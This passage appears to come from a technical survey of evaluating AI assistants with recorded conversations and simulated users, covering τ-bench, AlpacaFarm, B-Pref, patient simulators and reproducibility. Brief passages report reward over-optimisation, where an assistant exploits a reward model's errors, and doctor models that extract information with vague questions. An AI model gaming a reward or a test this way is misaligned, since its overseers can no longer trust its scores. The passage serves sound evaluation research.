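A static dataset can include long conversations. A researcher can give an assistant forty turns of someone else's chat and see how it replies, but this doesn't show whether the assistant would have created that situation itself. Complete logs of an assistant's own conversations are better evidence, and Ibrahim and colleagues mention a study that combined millions of ChatGPT conversations with surveys of the users' wellbeing over time. Such a study can find patterns, but it can't easily show whether the assistant made people lonelier or whether lonelier people talked to it more. It also can't be done before an assistant has users.

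They also object that standard datasets assume a universal user. Prompts mostly come from researchers and crowd workers, while real users differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, which affect how models respond. Collecting more varied prompts can partly fix this, but it won't show how an older or less confident user would respond to a confusing answer.

### Where fixed data is the better choice

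Researchers can answer many questions about an assistant without a conversation. To find out whether it will explain how to make a weapon, or whether it insults people who write in a particular dialect, they can send a prompt and read the reply. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that static tests work well for this kind of harmful content. They add that once an experiment with people has linked a specific pattern of wording to a harm, researchers can look for that pattern with a cheap static test.

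Real logs also contain wording that researchers and simulators would not produce, including typing errors, half-explained problems and changes of subject. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models will misbehave after release. The sample excludes users who did not allow their data to be used for improving models, as well as conversations with attached files. Outside researchers mostly have to rely on older public collections, such as WildChat. OpenAI had five recent models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations to test whether public data gives similar results to its private data. It was concerned that people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and that the way people use AI has changed since WildChat was collected.

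Static tests can also be repeated exactly, so differences between users can't affect the comparison. Live tests lack this advantage. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) notes that adaptive tests avoid mismatched messages but may give each system a different conversation history, which makes detailed comparisons difficult. Researchers can also rerun a static test on the day a new model comes out, and they only need to generate and mark the replies. When people do the marking, reading an excerpt takes less work than holding a conversation, although *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) cautions that an outside reader can only guess how satisfied the user would have been.

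A fixed dataset becomes a less reliable test after it is made public. Its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the test. Developers may also tune their models to a well-known benchmark without improving them in general. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) warns that static tests become more vulnerable to both problems as models and their training data grow. Private logs are less exposed to these problems, but other teams cannot check results based on them.

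### A recorded opening and a live continuation

Researchers can combine a fixed dataset with live interaction by taking the opening of a real conversation and letting a person or a simulated human continue it with the assistant being tested. The problem and its wording then come from a real user, and everything the person or simulated human writes afterwards responds to the assistant being tested. Some safety audits start from real transcripts this way.

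*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) does this with recorded sessions between programmers and coding assistants. A new assistant receives the original code and the programmer's opening request. A language model then plays the programmer, using a description of what the programmer wanted, what they would accept and what prompted each request. This description is extracted from the recording. For example, if the programmer had objected to the old assistant saving changes too early, the simulated programmer objects only if the new assistant also saves changes too early.

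An earlier method chose which of the programmer's recorded messages to send and when. With that method, 96.1% of the replays contained at least one turn in which the simulated programmer just accepted the assistant's work or told it to continue, usually because no recorded message fitted. With the new method, the figure was 5.6%, according to a language model that labelled the errors. Kim and colleagues also had one assistant avoid everything the real programmer had objected to and another assistant repeat it. A faithful simulator should produce better results for the assistant that avoids those actions, and the new simulator did so in 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With the three other simulators, the figure was between 50.6% and 55.6%, not clearly better than chance.

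The continuation is still simulated, however. In 52% of the replays, the simulated programmer asked for extra work that the real one never requested. A language model rated the similarity of single simulated replies to the real ones at 53.2 out of 100, and the rating fell to 44.9 when the simulator had to write three in a row. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) describes the same problem in models of people learned from logs, whose errors accumulate as the interaction goes on. A recruited person could write the continuation instead, but they would be pursuing someone else's goal, and the study would have the usual cost of recruiting participants.

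The point at which the researcher cuts the recording also matters. If the cut comes after the traveller's opening message, the history contains no replies from the older assistant, but she may never mention her false belief. If it comes after her remark about losing the $210, the false belief is certain to come up, but the history includes the older assistant's unhelpful reply. Regenerating the last few messages does not entirely remove the older assistant's influence. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked models how likely various transcripts were to have come from tests. Which model had originally written a transcript explained 8% to 11% of the variation in their answers, even after they had regenerated its last nine messages.

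The state of the world outside the conversation also has to be restored to the same point. The traveller's refund depends on the time of day, and her 35-dollar option depends on the price of a seat that may have sold since. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) does this for simulated conversations by saving the messages and the state of the tools before each user turn, so researchers can return to any point and try a different reply. Ordinary chat logs rarely contain all this information. Kim and colleagues could use only 65 of the 109 sessions in one of their collections, partly because they needed sessions whose work a new assistant could redo without outside resources.

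A recording also doesn't reveal all of the hidden goal. The airline's log shows that the traveller turned down a 120-dollar upgrade, but it doesn't include her 60-dollar limit because the older assistant never asked. A simulator built from that log would have to guess whether she would pay 35 dollars for a Friday seat, and the score would depend on that guess.

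## How is a simulated human built?

A researcher who writes a simulated traveller from scratch can set her budget instead of guessing it from a log, but must also decide everything else about her. The table gives one possible specification.

| Part | Specification for the traveller |
|---|---|
| Hidden goal | Fly from New York to Seattle on Friday instead of Thursday, for at most 60 dollars more. If that is impossible, keep the Thursday flight. |
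| Profile | Flies twice a year. Polite, writes one or two sentences at a time, doesn't argue with staff. |
| Knowledge | Knows her booking number, the 210-dollar fare and that she booked yesterday evening. Believes airlines never refund basic economy tickets. Doesn't know the 24-hour rule or Friday's prices. |
| Choosing the next turn | Ask to move to Friday. If the assistant refuses, say that cancelling would lose the 210 dollars. Give the budget only in answer to a question about it. Drop the false belief only if the assistant explains the refund. Accept a Friday seat within budget and decline anything else. |
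| Stopping | Say goodbye once the assistant confirms a Friday seat, or once it has nothing new to offer. Stop after 12 messages in any case. |
| Feedback | Rate the assistant from 1 to 5, using only what she learned in the conversation. Then say whether she could have cancelled for a refund. |

Each of these lines can change the score. If the traveller left after the first refusal, the assistant would have no chance to correct her false belief. If she stayed for 12 messages whatever happened, an assistant could find the answer by suggesting one option after another. The goal needs a fallback because a program can only check the outcome if it has a correct outcome to compare it with. Yao and colleagues found that leaving out a detail such as the preferred payment method could lead the simulated customer to choose differently between runs.

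The profile matters most when a test concerns how an assistant treats people. For example, an assistant can easily sell an upgrade to a simulated traveller who never argues. Yao and colleagues tell one simulated shopper that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". When Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real participants in *Lost in Simulation*, they removed names and personality cues like these from the instructions to keep them from influencing how either group behaved.

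Designers have used three main methods to choose a simulated human's next turn: a stack of things to say, a formula based on a known reward, and a language model with written instructions.

### A stack of things still to say

The agenda-based simulator that Schatzmann and colleagues built for a tourist-information system separates what the simulated person wants from what they still have to say. The goal, $G = (C, R)$, consists of constraints $C$, such as a central bar that serves beer, and requests $R$, such as the bar's name, address and phone number. The program first turns each constraint into a statement and each request into a question, then puts them in a stack, called the agenda, with a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn, the simulated person takes the top $n$ items off the stack and says them, where $n$ is random but usually small.

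In the paper's example, the tourist asks for a bar serving beer, which takes two items off the stack. The system mishears, offers a wine bar and asks about the price range. The program then adds two items, a correction at the top and the answer "cheap" just below it. The tourist says "No, beer please!" and mentions the price only on the next turn. When the system names a suitable bar and its street, the program deletes the questions about name and address, leaving the phone number request and the goodbye.

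If the assistant's message $a_t$ has $M$ parts, and part $i$ adds item $p_i$ to the stack, the probability of a particular set of additions is

$$P(p_1, \dots, p_M \mid a_t, G) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} P(p_i \mid a_t^{(i)}, G)$$

Each addition depends only on the goal and one part of the message, so the model has few probabilities. Schatzmann and colleagues could set them by hand, without recorded dialogues to learn from. The stack can also determine when a conversation ends. In *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020), the conversation ends when the stack is empty.

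The flight traveller's stack would have the request for Friday at the top, a question about the total price below it and a goodbye at the bottom. A refusal would add the remark about losing 210 dollars, and a question about her budget would add the answer "60 dollars". She wouldn't reveal her budget unless asked, because nothing else can put it on the stack.

The drawback is that a designer has to write a rule for every reply that matters. If the assistant offers to hold a Friday seat while the simulated user thinks it over, and no rule covers this, she ignores the offer and moves on to the next item on the stack. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) reports many such corner cases even in a simple restaurant search, and describes writing the rules as labour-intensive and error-prone. According to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*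 (2023), taking several items from the stack at once only makes sense if they share an intent and can merge into one message, or if the designer has defined compound messages.

### A known reward with programmed mistakes

Some tests need only a series of choices from the human side. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one, and the program learns the task from these choices. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced the teacher with a formula. They used four simulated robot tasks, including walking and pressing a button, in which a known reward function gives every step a score. If clip $i$ has $H$ steps and its step $t$ earns reward $r_t^i$, the simulated teacher prefers it to clip $j$ with probability

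$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^i\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^i\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^j\right)}$$

The researchers began with a perfect teacher and changed one setting at a time to imitate human failings. Of the five settings, two are in the formula and three are outside it.

| Failing | Setting | Perfect teacher | Flawed teacher | Effect |
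|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | $\beta$ | Infinite | 1 | Makes close calls unpredictable; at 0, every choice is a coin toss |
| Short-sightedness | $\gamma$ | 1 | 0.9 | Each step counts 10% less than the one after it |
| Mistakes | $\epsilon$ | 0 | 0.1 | Reverses one choice in ten |
| Skipped questions | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ | 0 | Above 0 | Discards the pair if even the better total is below the threshold |
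| Ties | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ | 0 | Above 0 | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than the threshold |

To see how the settings combine, suppose the simulated traveller compares two conversations in which the assistant sends three replies. The points below are invented and measure how well each reply serves her. In conversation 1, the assistant explains the refund immediately, which earns 2 points, and its other replies earn nothing. In conversation 2, only the last reply earns anything, 1 point. Let $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The 2 points come two steps before the end, so they count as $0.9^2 \times 2 = 1.62$, and she prefers conversation 1 with probability

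$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{1.62}}{e^{1.62} + e^{1}} = \frac{5.05}{5.05 + 2.72} \approx 0.65$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the probability would be 0.73. Adding a 10% mistake rate to the short-sighted version gives $0.65 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0.1 = 0.62$. The program checks for skips and ties before calculating any of these probabilities, using totals without the short-sightedness. With a tie threshold of 1.5, it would declare a tie, because the totals of 2 and 1 differ by only 1. Short-sightedness has a much larger effect on long clips. In a clip of 50 steps, the first step counts about 0.6% as much as the last.

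Because the researchers know the true reward, they can measure exactly how much each failing reduces a learning method's performance. The two methods that Lee, Smith and colleagues tested did fairly well when the teacher answered correctly, but often did badly with a random or mistaken teacher. On a harder task with a four-legged robot, teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the perfect teacher.

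However, these errors are a poor model of the traveller's false belief, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, while a false belief pushes her choices in the same direction every time. The formula also gives the simulated person access to the true reward. If an assistant invents a fee and the reward function penalises this, the simulated traveller will tend to mark the assistant down, even though a real traveller might be unable to tell that the fee was invented. A test of deception therefore needs to specify separately what the person can see.

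### A language model with written instructions

The language model that plays the customer in τ-bench was originally a version of GPT-4. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The two sides of the conversation and the scoring program have access to different information:

| Information | Simulated customer | Assistant | Scoring program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's instruction | Sees it | Doesn't see it | Doesn't use it |
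| Chat messages | Sees them | Sees them | Searches the assistant's messages for required facts |
| Company policy | Doesn't see it | Sees it | Doesn't use it |
| Tool calls and results | Doesn't see them | Sees them | Doesn't use them |
| Company database | No access | Reads and changes it with tools | Compares its final state with the correct one |

One customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The only correct change to the database is returning the bottle, and the assistant must also mention 54.04 and 41.64. It can ask questions in any order and look up anything, but it gets no marks if it also exchanges the chair.

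To turn the flight example into such a task, a researcher would store a correct final database in which the Thursday booking is cancelled and the traveller has a basic economy seat on Friday. The required fact might be the refund of 210 dollars. An assistant that wrote "you would lose your 210" would also pass that check because the program only looks for matching text, so a test of honesty needs a judge who reads the sentence.

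Yao and colleagues took several rounds to write an instruction with only one correct outcome. They drafted it, ran an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the conversation and removed ambiguities. They ran each retail task more than 40 times. Even so, when they examined 40 failures by GPT-4o, they traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instruction, which they then fixed. They acknowledge that using one assistant to refine the tasks may have introduced some bias.

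The customer model's wording is deliberately random, so the same task produces a different conversation each time. τ-bench uses this variation to measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task. If the assistant succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. For example, six successes in eight trials give an estimate of $15/28$, or 54%, for $k = 2$. In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts.

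Newer benchmarks have kept the basic design. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with an assistant that uses tools, and its tasks can span several services. A successor to τ-bench gives the customer tools too, so both sides can act in its telecoms tasks (*MUA-RL*, 2025), much as a caller to technical support has to do part of the work.

### A tracker that decides what to reveal

If the traveller's budget is in a language model's instructions, the model has access to it at every turn, and the budget stays out of the conversation only if the model follows the instruction to withhold it. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in tests of language models as doctors. The doctor models could get more information from a simulated patient by repeatedly asking vague questions,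 which defeated the purpose of testing whether they asked good ones.

Liao and colleagues therefore added a tracker, which processes each message from the doctor before the patient replies:

1. It classifies the message as a question, advice, a demand for a physical action, an unrelated remark or a conclusion.
2. If the message is a question or advice, it decides whether the message is specific or vague.
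3. If it is specific, it searches the patient's record for a passage that answers it.
4. A separate reply generator receives the conversation so far, a rule for that kind of message, and only the passage that the search found.

The reply generator never receives the rest of the record, so it can't leak it. If the doctor asks where it hurts and the record contains the answer, the patient gives it. If the doctor's question is too broad, the patient asks for a more specific one. There are ten types of message, counting the opening message and dividing questions and advice into those that match the record, those that don't and those that are too vague.

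Liao and colleagues measured leaks by comparing the wording of each reply with the whole record and with the relevant passage. They tested the simulator on 4,000 questions based on 50 hospital cases. The simulator behaved more like people playing patients than the other simulators did, and it outperformed ordinary GPT-4 on every measure. The restriction also meant that the model playing the doctor had to gather information. In another 50 hospital cases, even GPT-4 uncovered only about 39% of the patient's information in that role.

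The tracker can turn a fact missing from the record into a denial. In one published conversation, a doctor asks about family history, the tracker finds nothing in the record, and the simulated patient replies that there is none. The study's honesty measure would not catch this error, because it checks whether such replies contain negative words, which a denial does. A safer rule would have the patient say they don't know unless the record rules something out.

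For the traveller, a tracker could release the 60-dollar limit when the assistant asks about her budget and withhold it when the assistant asks whether there is anything else it should know. A real customer might well mention her budget in reply to the second question, so the test rules a tracker enforces can be stricter than ordinary conversation.

Trackers can also prevent forgetting. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with the older idea of an agenda. One call to the model adds, removes or changes items on the agenda's stack, or leaves it alone. A second call then uses the stack to write the message. For example, once the assistant had explained the refund, the first call could change the traveller's request from moving her ticket to cancelling and rebooking.

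They tested this on τ³-bench, a corrected version of τ-bench's successor, and scored how faithfully each simulator followed its instructions. With the largest model they used, the retail score rose from 73.1 to 91.3 out of 100. A language model assigned these scores, but the researchers say its scores agree well with experts' judgements. Because the score measures how closely a simulator keeps to its script, it does not show that the simulator resembles a person, who may well forget part of what they came for. Other designers train simulators on human conversations instead.

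### Faults that change the score

A fault on the human side can make an assistant look better or worse than it is.

| Fault | What the traveller might do | Likely effect on the assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking the goal | Mentions her 60-dollar limit in her first message | Too high, because the assistant doesn't have to ask |
| Forgetting the goal | Accepts a Saturday flight | Too low, because the final booking is wrong |
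| Slipping into the assistant's role | Offers to search for Friday fares | Either, depending on whether she does the assistant's work or derails it |
| Ending too early | Says goodbye after hearing about the refund but before rebooking | Too low, because the assistant can't finish |
| Knowing too much | Brings up the 24-hour rule herself | Too high, because the assistant doesn't have to correct her |

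Language models are prone to all of these. They can slip into the assistant's role because their developers trained them for it. The simulated patient in the conversation about family history ends by restating the doctor's advice point by point, which reads more like a chatbot's summary than a patient's reply. Yao and colleagues describe a milder case of forgetting, in which a shopper approves the assistant's recommended lamp without checking its features.

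Agenda-based simulators keep better track of the goal, but they can reveal too much if they take several items off the stack at once, and they can end a conversation early if a rule wrongly deletes an item. The main fault of B-Pref's simulated teachers is that they judge by a reward that a real person may not be able to observe. They can't end a conversation early or break character, because they don't converse or play a role.

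These faults are common enough to affect results. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed τ-bench conversations and attributed 40% of the failures to the simulated customer alone and 49% to the assistant alone. Automatic scoring would have counted all 45 against the assistant.

Zheng and colleagues kept the assistant the same and compared their simulator with the standard one, using six language models to play the customer. The new simulator followed its instructions better with every model, in both retail and airline tasks. In retail, the assistant's success rate rose with all six models, by as much as 21 percentage points. In the airline tasks, the rate fell with four of the six. One possible reason is that the standard simulator was giving away information the assistant should have had to ask for, a kind of shortcut that Zheng and colleagues warn can lead an assistant to success.

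Researchers who read only the failed conversations will find forgotten goals and early goodbyes, but they will miss many leaks, because a leak can turn a failure into a pass. They need to read a sample of the successful conversations as well.

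## What do simulated humans gain in cost, control and repeatability?

A simulated test always costs something, because people must be paid to read the transcripts for leaks. The simulation itself can still be very cheap, and research on feedback provides an early, detailed measurement of the savings.

### Judgements at a forty-fifth of the price

Developers often train assistants on people's choices between two replies to the same instruction. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the people with language models. The published version reports that an experiment costs $70 and takes hours with simulated choices, compared with $3,150 and days with crowd workers.

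AlpacaFarm simulates feedback on single replies, so its prices do not apply to conversations. A model simulating a traveller has to reprocess the whole conversation before each message, so doubling the conversation's length can roughly quadruple the text it processes. The assistant costs the same to run whether the user is real or simulated.

Cheap simulated choices are useful only if they lead researchers to the same decisions as human choices. To check this, Dubois and colleagues applied several training methods twice, once with simulated choices and once with crowd workers' choices. Simulated annotators then ranked the first set of models, and people ranked the second. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. The correlation was 0.94 without ready-made models such as GPT-4, which differ so much in quality that they are easy to rank.

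A single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of human annotators about as often as another human did (65% against 66%), but it gave a false picture of training. Developers usually can't ask people about every reply, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices, and then train the assistant to score well on it. At first, higher scores go with better replies. Eventually the assistant starts to exploit the reward model's errors, and its replies get worse while its score keeps rising. Dubois and colleagues observed this over-optimisation with human feedback but not with the single GPT-4 prompt. A researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

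The likely reason is that GPT-4 was too consistent. One of its choices differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. Consistent choices are easy for a reward model to learn, which leaves few errors for the trained model to exploit. Dubois and colleagues therefore built 13 simulated annotators with different prompts, five based on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. For training, they also reversed 25% of the choices at random. Over-optimisation then appeared, mostly because of the random reversals. The lowest reversal rate they tried that worked was 25%, so the simulator reproduces over-optimisation partly because they tuned it to do so.

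The noise also made the simulator less useful for producing a good assistant. People preferred the replies of a model trained on the noisy choices to Davinci003's 43% of the time, slightly less than the 44% for the model before this training. The figure was 50% after training on the consistent GPT-4 choices and 55% after training on human choices. Dubois and colleagues wanted to compare training methods, which called for a different simulator than producing a good assistant would.

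### Changing one trait at a time

A researcher can recruit patient and impatient travellers, but the two groups will also differ in age, income and much else. With a simulated traveller, the researcher can change one line of the instructions and keep the rest the same.

*ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of customer support for online shopping, includes a comparison of this kind, with Qwen-Max playing the customers and GPT-4o the assistant throughout. It ran the same 20 tasks with every combination of three traits. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

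| Customer | Patient, clear | Patient, vague | Impatient, clear | Impatient, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 58.3 | 45.0 | 48.1 | 45.0 |
| Angry | 55.0 | 45.0 | 46.6 | 40.0 |

Making a calm, patient and clear customer vague lowers success by 13.3 points, while making the customer only impatient lowers it by 10.2 and only angry by 3.3. But if the calm customer is already impatient, vagueness lowers success by only another 3.1 points. The average drop across all four pairs that differ only in clarity is about 8.3 points, so testing vagueness only on patient customers would have overestimated its usual effect.

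These traits matter a good deal in the tasks tested, so the effects are probably larger than on ordinary requests. With three runs per task, each cell would contain 60 conversations. If the conversations were independent, the difference between two cells would have a standard error of about 9 points, so the 3-point effect of anger could easily be chance.

Editing one line of a simulated person's description doesn't guarantee that everything else about them stays the same. If a researcher changes "flies twice a year" to "flies every week", the model may also play a wealthier and more assertive traveller. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, describe this problem in simulations of consumer demand, which they compared with a real experiment on 40 products. Stating the customer's income would hold it steady, but they warn that the model then gives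 income more weight than a real customer would. They suggest instead telling the simulated customer how the experiment is designed, which experimenters usually keep from human participants. This improved the results with every model they tested.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) is more favourable to stating the relevant attributes, which made its estimates more stable. It also proposes checking an outcome that the change could not have caused, such as each simulated traveller's age. If the impatient travellers turn out younger on average, the instruction has changed more than patience. The paper recommends treating simulated experiments as observational by default, as though people had not been randomly assigned to groups.

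Researchers can also check a trait's effect by wording the trait in several ways. "Impatient", "in a hurry" and "will leave after two unhelpful replies" may produce different travellers. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that the effect of a trait is well defined only if it is stable across such wordings or the researcher can justify averaging over them.

A simulator can also exaggerate a trait. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), a test that takes place in interactive virtual worlds, simulated novices succeeded 25% of the time and simulated experts 100%. Human participants improved from 50% on their first unassisted attempt to 79.3% on their last. The gap between simulated novices and experts was more than twice as large as the human improvement, although practice within one study is not the same as the difference between novices and experts.

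### Fix the traveller, not how she ends up

Researchers sometimes want to control what happens in a conversation, for instance by testing an assistant on customers who become frustrated. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can ruin the test when the simulator is trained on old conversations labelled by outcome, such as "ended up frustrated". The old assistant's bad answers may have caused the frustration, but a simulator given that label acts frustrated even when a new assistant does everything right.

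In their shopping example, one product sells 80% of the time when an assistant recommends it, and another sells 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its customers bought something, and a simulator trained on these outcomes learns to buy half the time. A new assistant that always recommends the better product would actually make a sale 80% of the time, but the simulation still gives 50% because the simulator decides whether to buy before the assistant recommends anything.

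Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend controlling only what is set before the conversation starts, such as the traveller's mood and how quickly bad answers annoy her. Her frustration can then grow or fade depending on what the assistant does. Researchers can no longer guarantee that every test will include a frustrated traveller, but a test of whether an assistant can calm people down has to allow it to succeed.

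### Going back to the same moment

Suppose the researcher saves a simulated conversation, along with the state of the tools and the simulator, just after the traveller remarks that cancelling would lose her $210. One copy continues with an assistant reply that explains the refund, and another with a reply that offers the $120 upgrade. Running each copy 200 times gives an estimate of

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x_{<t}, a_t = \text{refund}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid x_{<t}, a_t = \text{upgrade}]$$

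where $x_{<t}$ is the conversation up to that point. Everything before the assistant's reply is identical, so none of it can explain the difference.

A recruited traveller can't respond to both replies from the same starting point, because she can't forget the first before reading the second. The researcher would have to give the two replies to different people, whose conversations had probably diverged by then. But the simulated result applies only to this traveller at this point in the conversation. To find out whether explaining the refund helps in general, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment from many different conversations.

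The traveller's hidden goal is the same in all 400 continuations, so a program can score them all by the same standard. Researchers can also keep the goal and change who plays the human. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces τ-bench's simulated customer with real people and keeps the tasks, assistant and scoring the same.

Finally, a researcher can test an untried assistant on simulated people who are in debt, confused or in crisis without putting anyone at risk. But researchers have little human data on rare users like these to check a simulator against, so the test may be inaccurate.

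### Three meanings of repeatable

Dubois and colleagues list reproducibility as an advantage of their simulator over human feedback. Whether a simulated test is reproducible depends on what must match when it is rerun: the transcript, the average score or the conclusion.

**The same transcript** is the hardest thing to reproduce. A language model normally picks each word, or piece of a word, at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely option. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 words or word pieces, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New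 York" and 8 as "New York City".

The answers varied because of how the server grouped requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depended on how many requests the server was handling together, and the tiny differences occasionally changed which word was most likely. After the lab made the calculations independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 without the fix.

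Researchers can apply the fix to models they run themselves, but *GYROval* (2026) notes that hosted services currently offer no such guarantee. Repeating a conversation exactly requires both the simulator and the assistant to be deterministic, because a changed word from either becomes part of the other's input.

Temperature 0 can also distort the result. A simulated traveller who would accept the upgrade 40% of the time at normal settings may refuse it every time at temperature 0, so the test would miss a common outcome.

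Two test runs can produce similar average scores even if their transcripts differ. If an assistant's true success rate is 60%, two runs of 200 independent conversations each will usually score within about 10 percentage points of each other. More conversations narrow that range only if the models stay the same, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that a model may be updated unnoticed partway through data collection.

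An average score can also stay the same while results on individual tasks change. Of 100 tasks, an assistant that passes tasks 1 to 60 in one run and tasks 41 to 100 in the next scores 60% both times. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) documents such reversals on individual questions in diffusion language models, which generate text differently from most chat assistants.

Researchers cannot exactly rerun a test once a model it used has been retired. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down Davinci003 on 4 January 2024. Four of AlpacaFarm's 13 annotators had used it, and Dubois and colleagues compared all the other models against it. In *τ²-bench*, τ-bench's successor, GPT-4.1 played the customer in the conversations that people checked for simulator errors. OpenAI plans to shut that model down on 14 January 2027, three months after giving notice.

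Models that anyone can download and keep are safer in this respect. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of this kind of test, considered only downloadable models for its simulated customer and chose GLM-5.2, which still needs eight high-end processors to run. A hosted OpenAI model judged the candidates' errors during selection. If that model becomes unavailable, another team could still run the simulated customer but could not repeat the selection.

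Reaching **the same conclusion** when a test is repeated usually matters most, and this is possible even if every score changes. If a new simulator lowers two assistants from 65% and 60% to 55% and 50%, the first is still better. But a new simulator may not shift both scores equally. When Seshadri and colleagues used a different version of Claude to play the customer, an assistant's success rate changed by nearly nine points. A change that large is enough to reverse many comparisons if it affects only one of the assistants. In AlpacaFarm, the choice of annotator did reverse a ranking. A single GPT-4 annotator ranked a method that picks the best of 1,024 replies far above PPO, a common training algorithm, while human annotators and the 13 simulated annotators both ranked PPO higher.

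For others to repeat or check a simulated test, its report needs to record:

- the exact versions of the simulator, assistant and judge, and the dates of every run
- all instructions, including each simulated person's hidden goal and traits
- temperature and other sampling settings, and for downloaded models the software and hardware
- the starting state of any database or tools, and the rule for ending a conversation
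- the number of tasks and of runs per task, with results for each task
- full transcripts, including failed and discarded ones
- how often the simulator made mistakes, and who or what counted them
- results with at least one other simulator.

The transcripts are especially valuable once a model has gone. Nobody can continue those conversations, but anyone can score them again.

### A very precise wrong answer

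Simulations are cheap enough to run in large numbers, but running more of them may do little to resolve doubts about their results. In AlpacaFarm, simulated annotators preferred ChatGPT's replies to Davinci003's 61.4% of the time, while people preferred them 52.9% of the time. Each figure comes from 805 instructions and has a standard error of 1.7 points, so more simulations would probably not close the 8.5-point gap.

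If the human figure is right, the simulated annotators have a bias $b$ of 8.5 points. With $n$ independent judgements and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for each, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

| Source | Judgements | Random error | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annotators | 805 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Simulated annotators | 8,050 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
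| Simulated annotators | 80,500 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| People | 100 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

A hundred times as many simulated judgements would reduce the typical error by less than 0.2 points. About 35 human judgements would be as accurate as any number of simulated ones. The estimate of the bias has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points. The comparison also assumes that AlpacaFarm's crowd workers are the people whose preferences matter. A few hundred human judgements would be enough to measure a bias of this size, and researchers can then correct for it statistically.

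Comparing two assistants removes the simulated annotators' bias only if that bias is the same for both. For Davinci001, another older model, the simulated figure was too low, at 24.4% compared with 32.5% from people. ChatGPT's lead over Davinci001 was therefore 37.0 points with simulated annotators and 20.4 with people.

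## Can a simulated human test whether an assistant learns what a person wants?

The traveller knows that she would pay up to 60 dollars extra for a Friday seat, but the assistant has to find this out. Theorists model the problem as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that depends on a goal only the person knows. Fern and colleagues described such games in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, measure how well the pair does by its expected total reward over $T$ steps:

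$$J(h, A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\big], \qquad r_t = R(s_t, u_t, a_t; g)$$

The reward $r_t$ at step $t$ depends on the situation $s_t$, the person's action $u_t$, the assistant's action $a_t$ and the hidden goal $g$. The factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. As before, the person's way of acting, $h$, can depend on $g$, but the assistant's way of acting, $A$, cannot.

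This gives the assistant a reason to ask questions. Suppose a traveller requests a Friday flight without naming a time, and 70% of such travellers want the morning flight while the rest want the evening one. The assistant scores 1 for booking the right flight and 0 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for asking a question because it takes up the traveller's time. Booking the morning flight immediately scores 0.7 on average, and asking first scores 0.9. But if a fifth of travellers, when asked, name a flight they turn out not to want, asking scores only 0.7, the same as booking immediately. The best assistant for simulated people who always know the answer may therefore not be the best one for real people.

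### A building game with real and simulated partners

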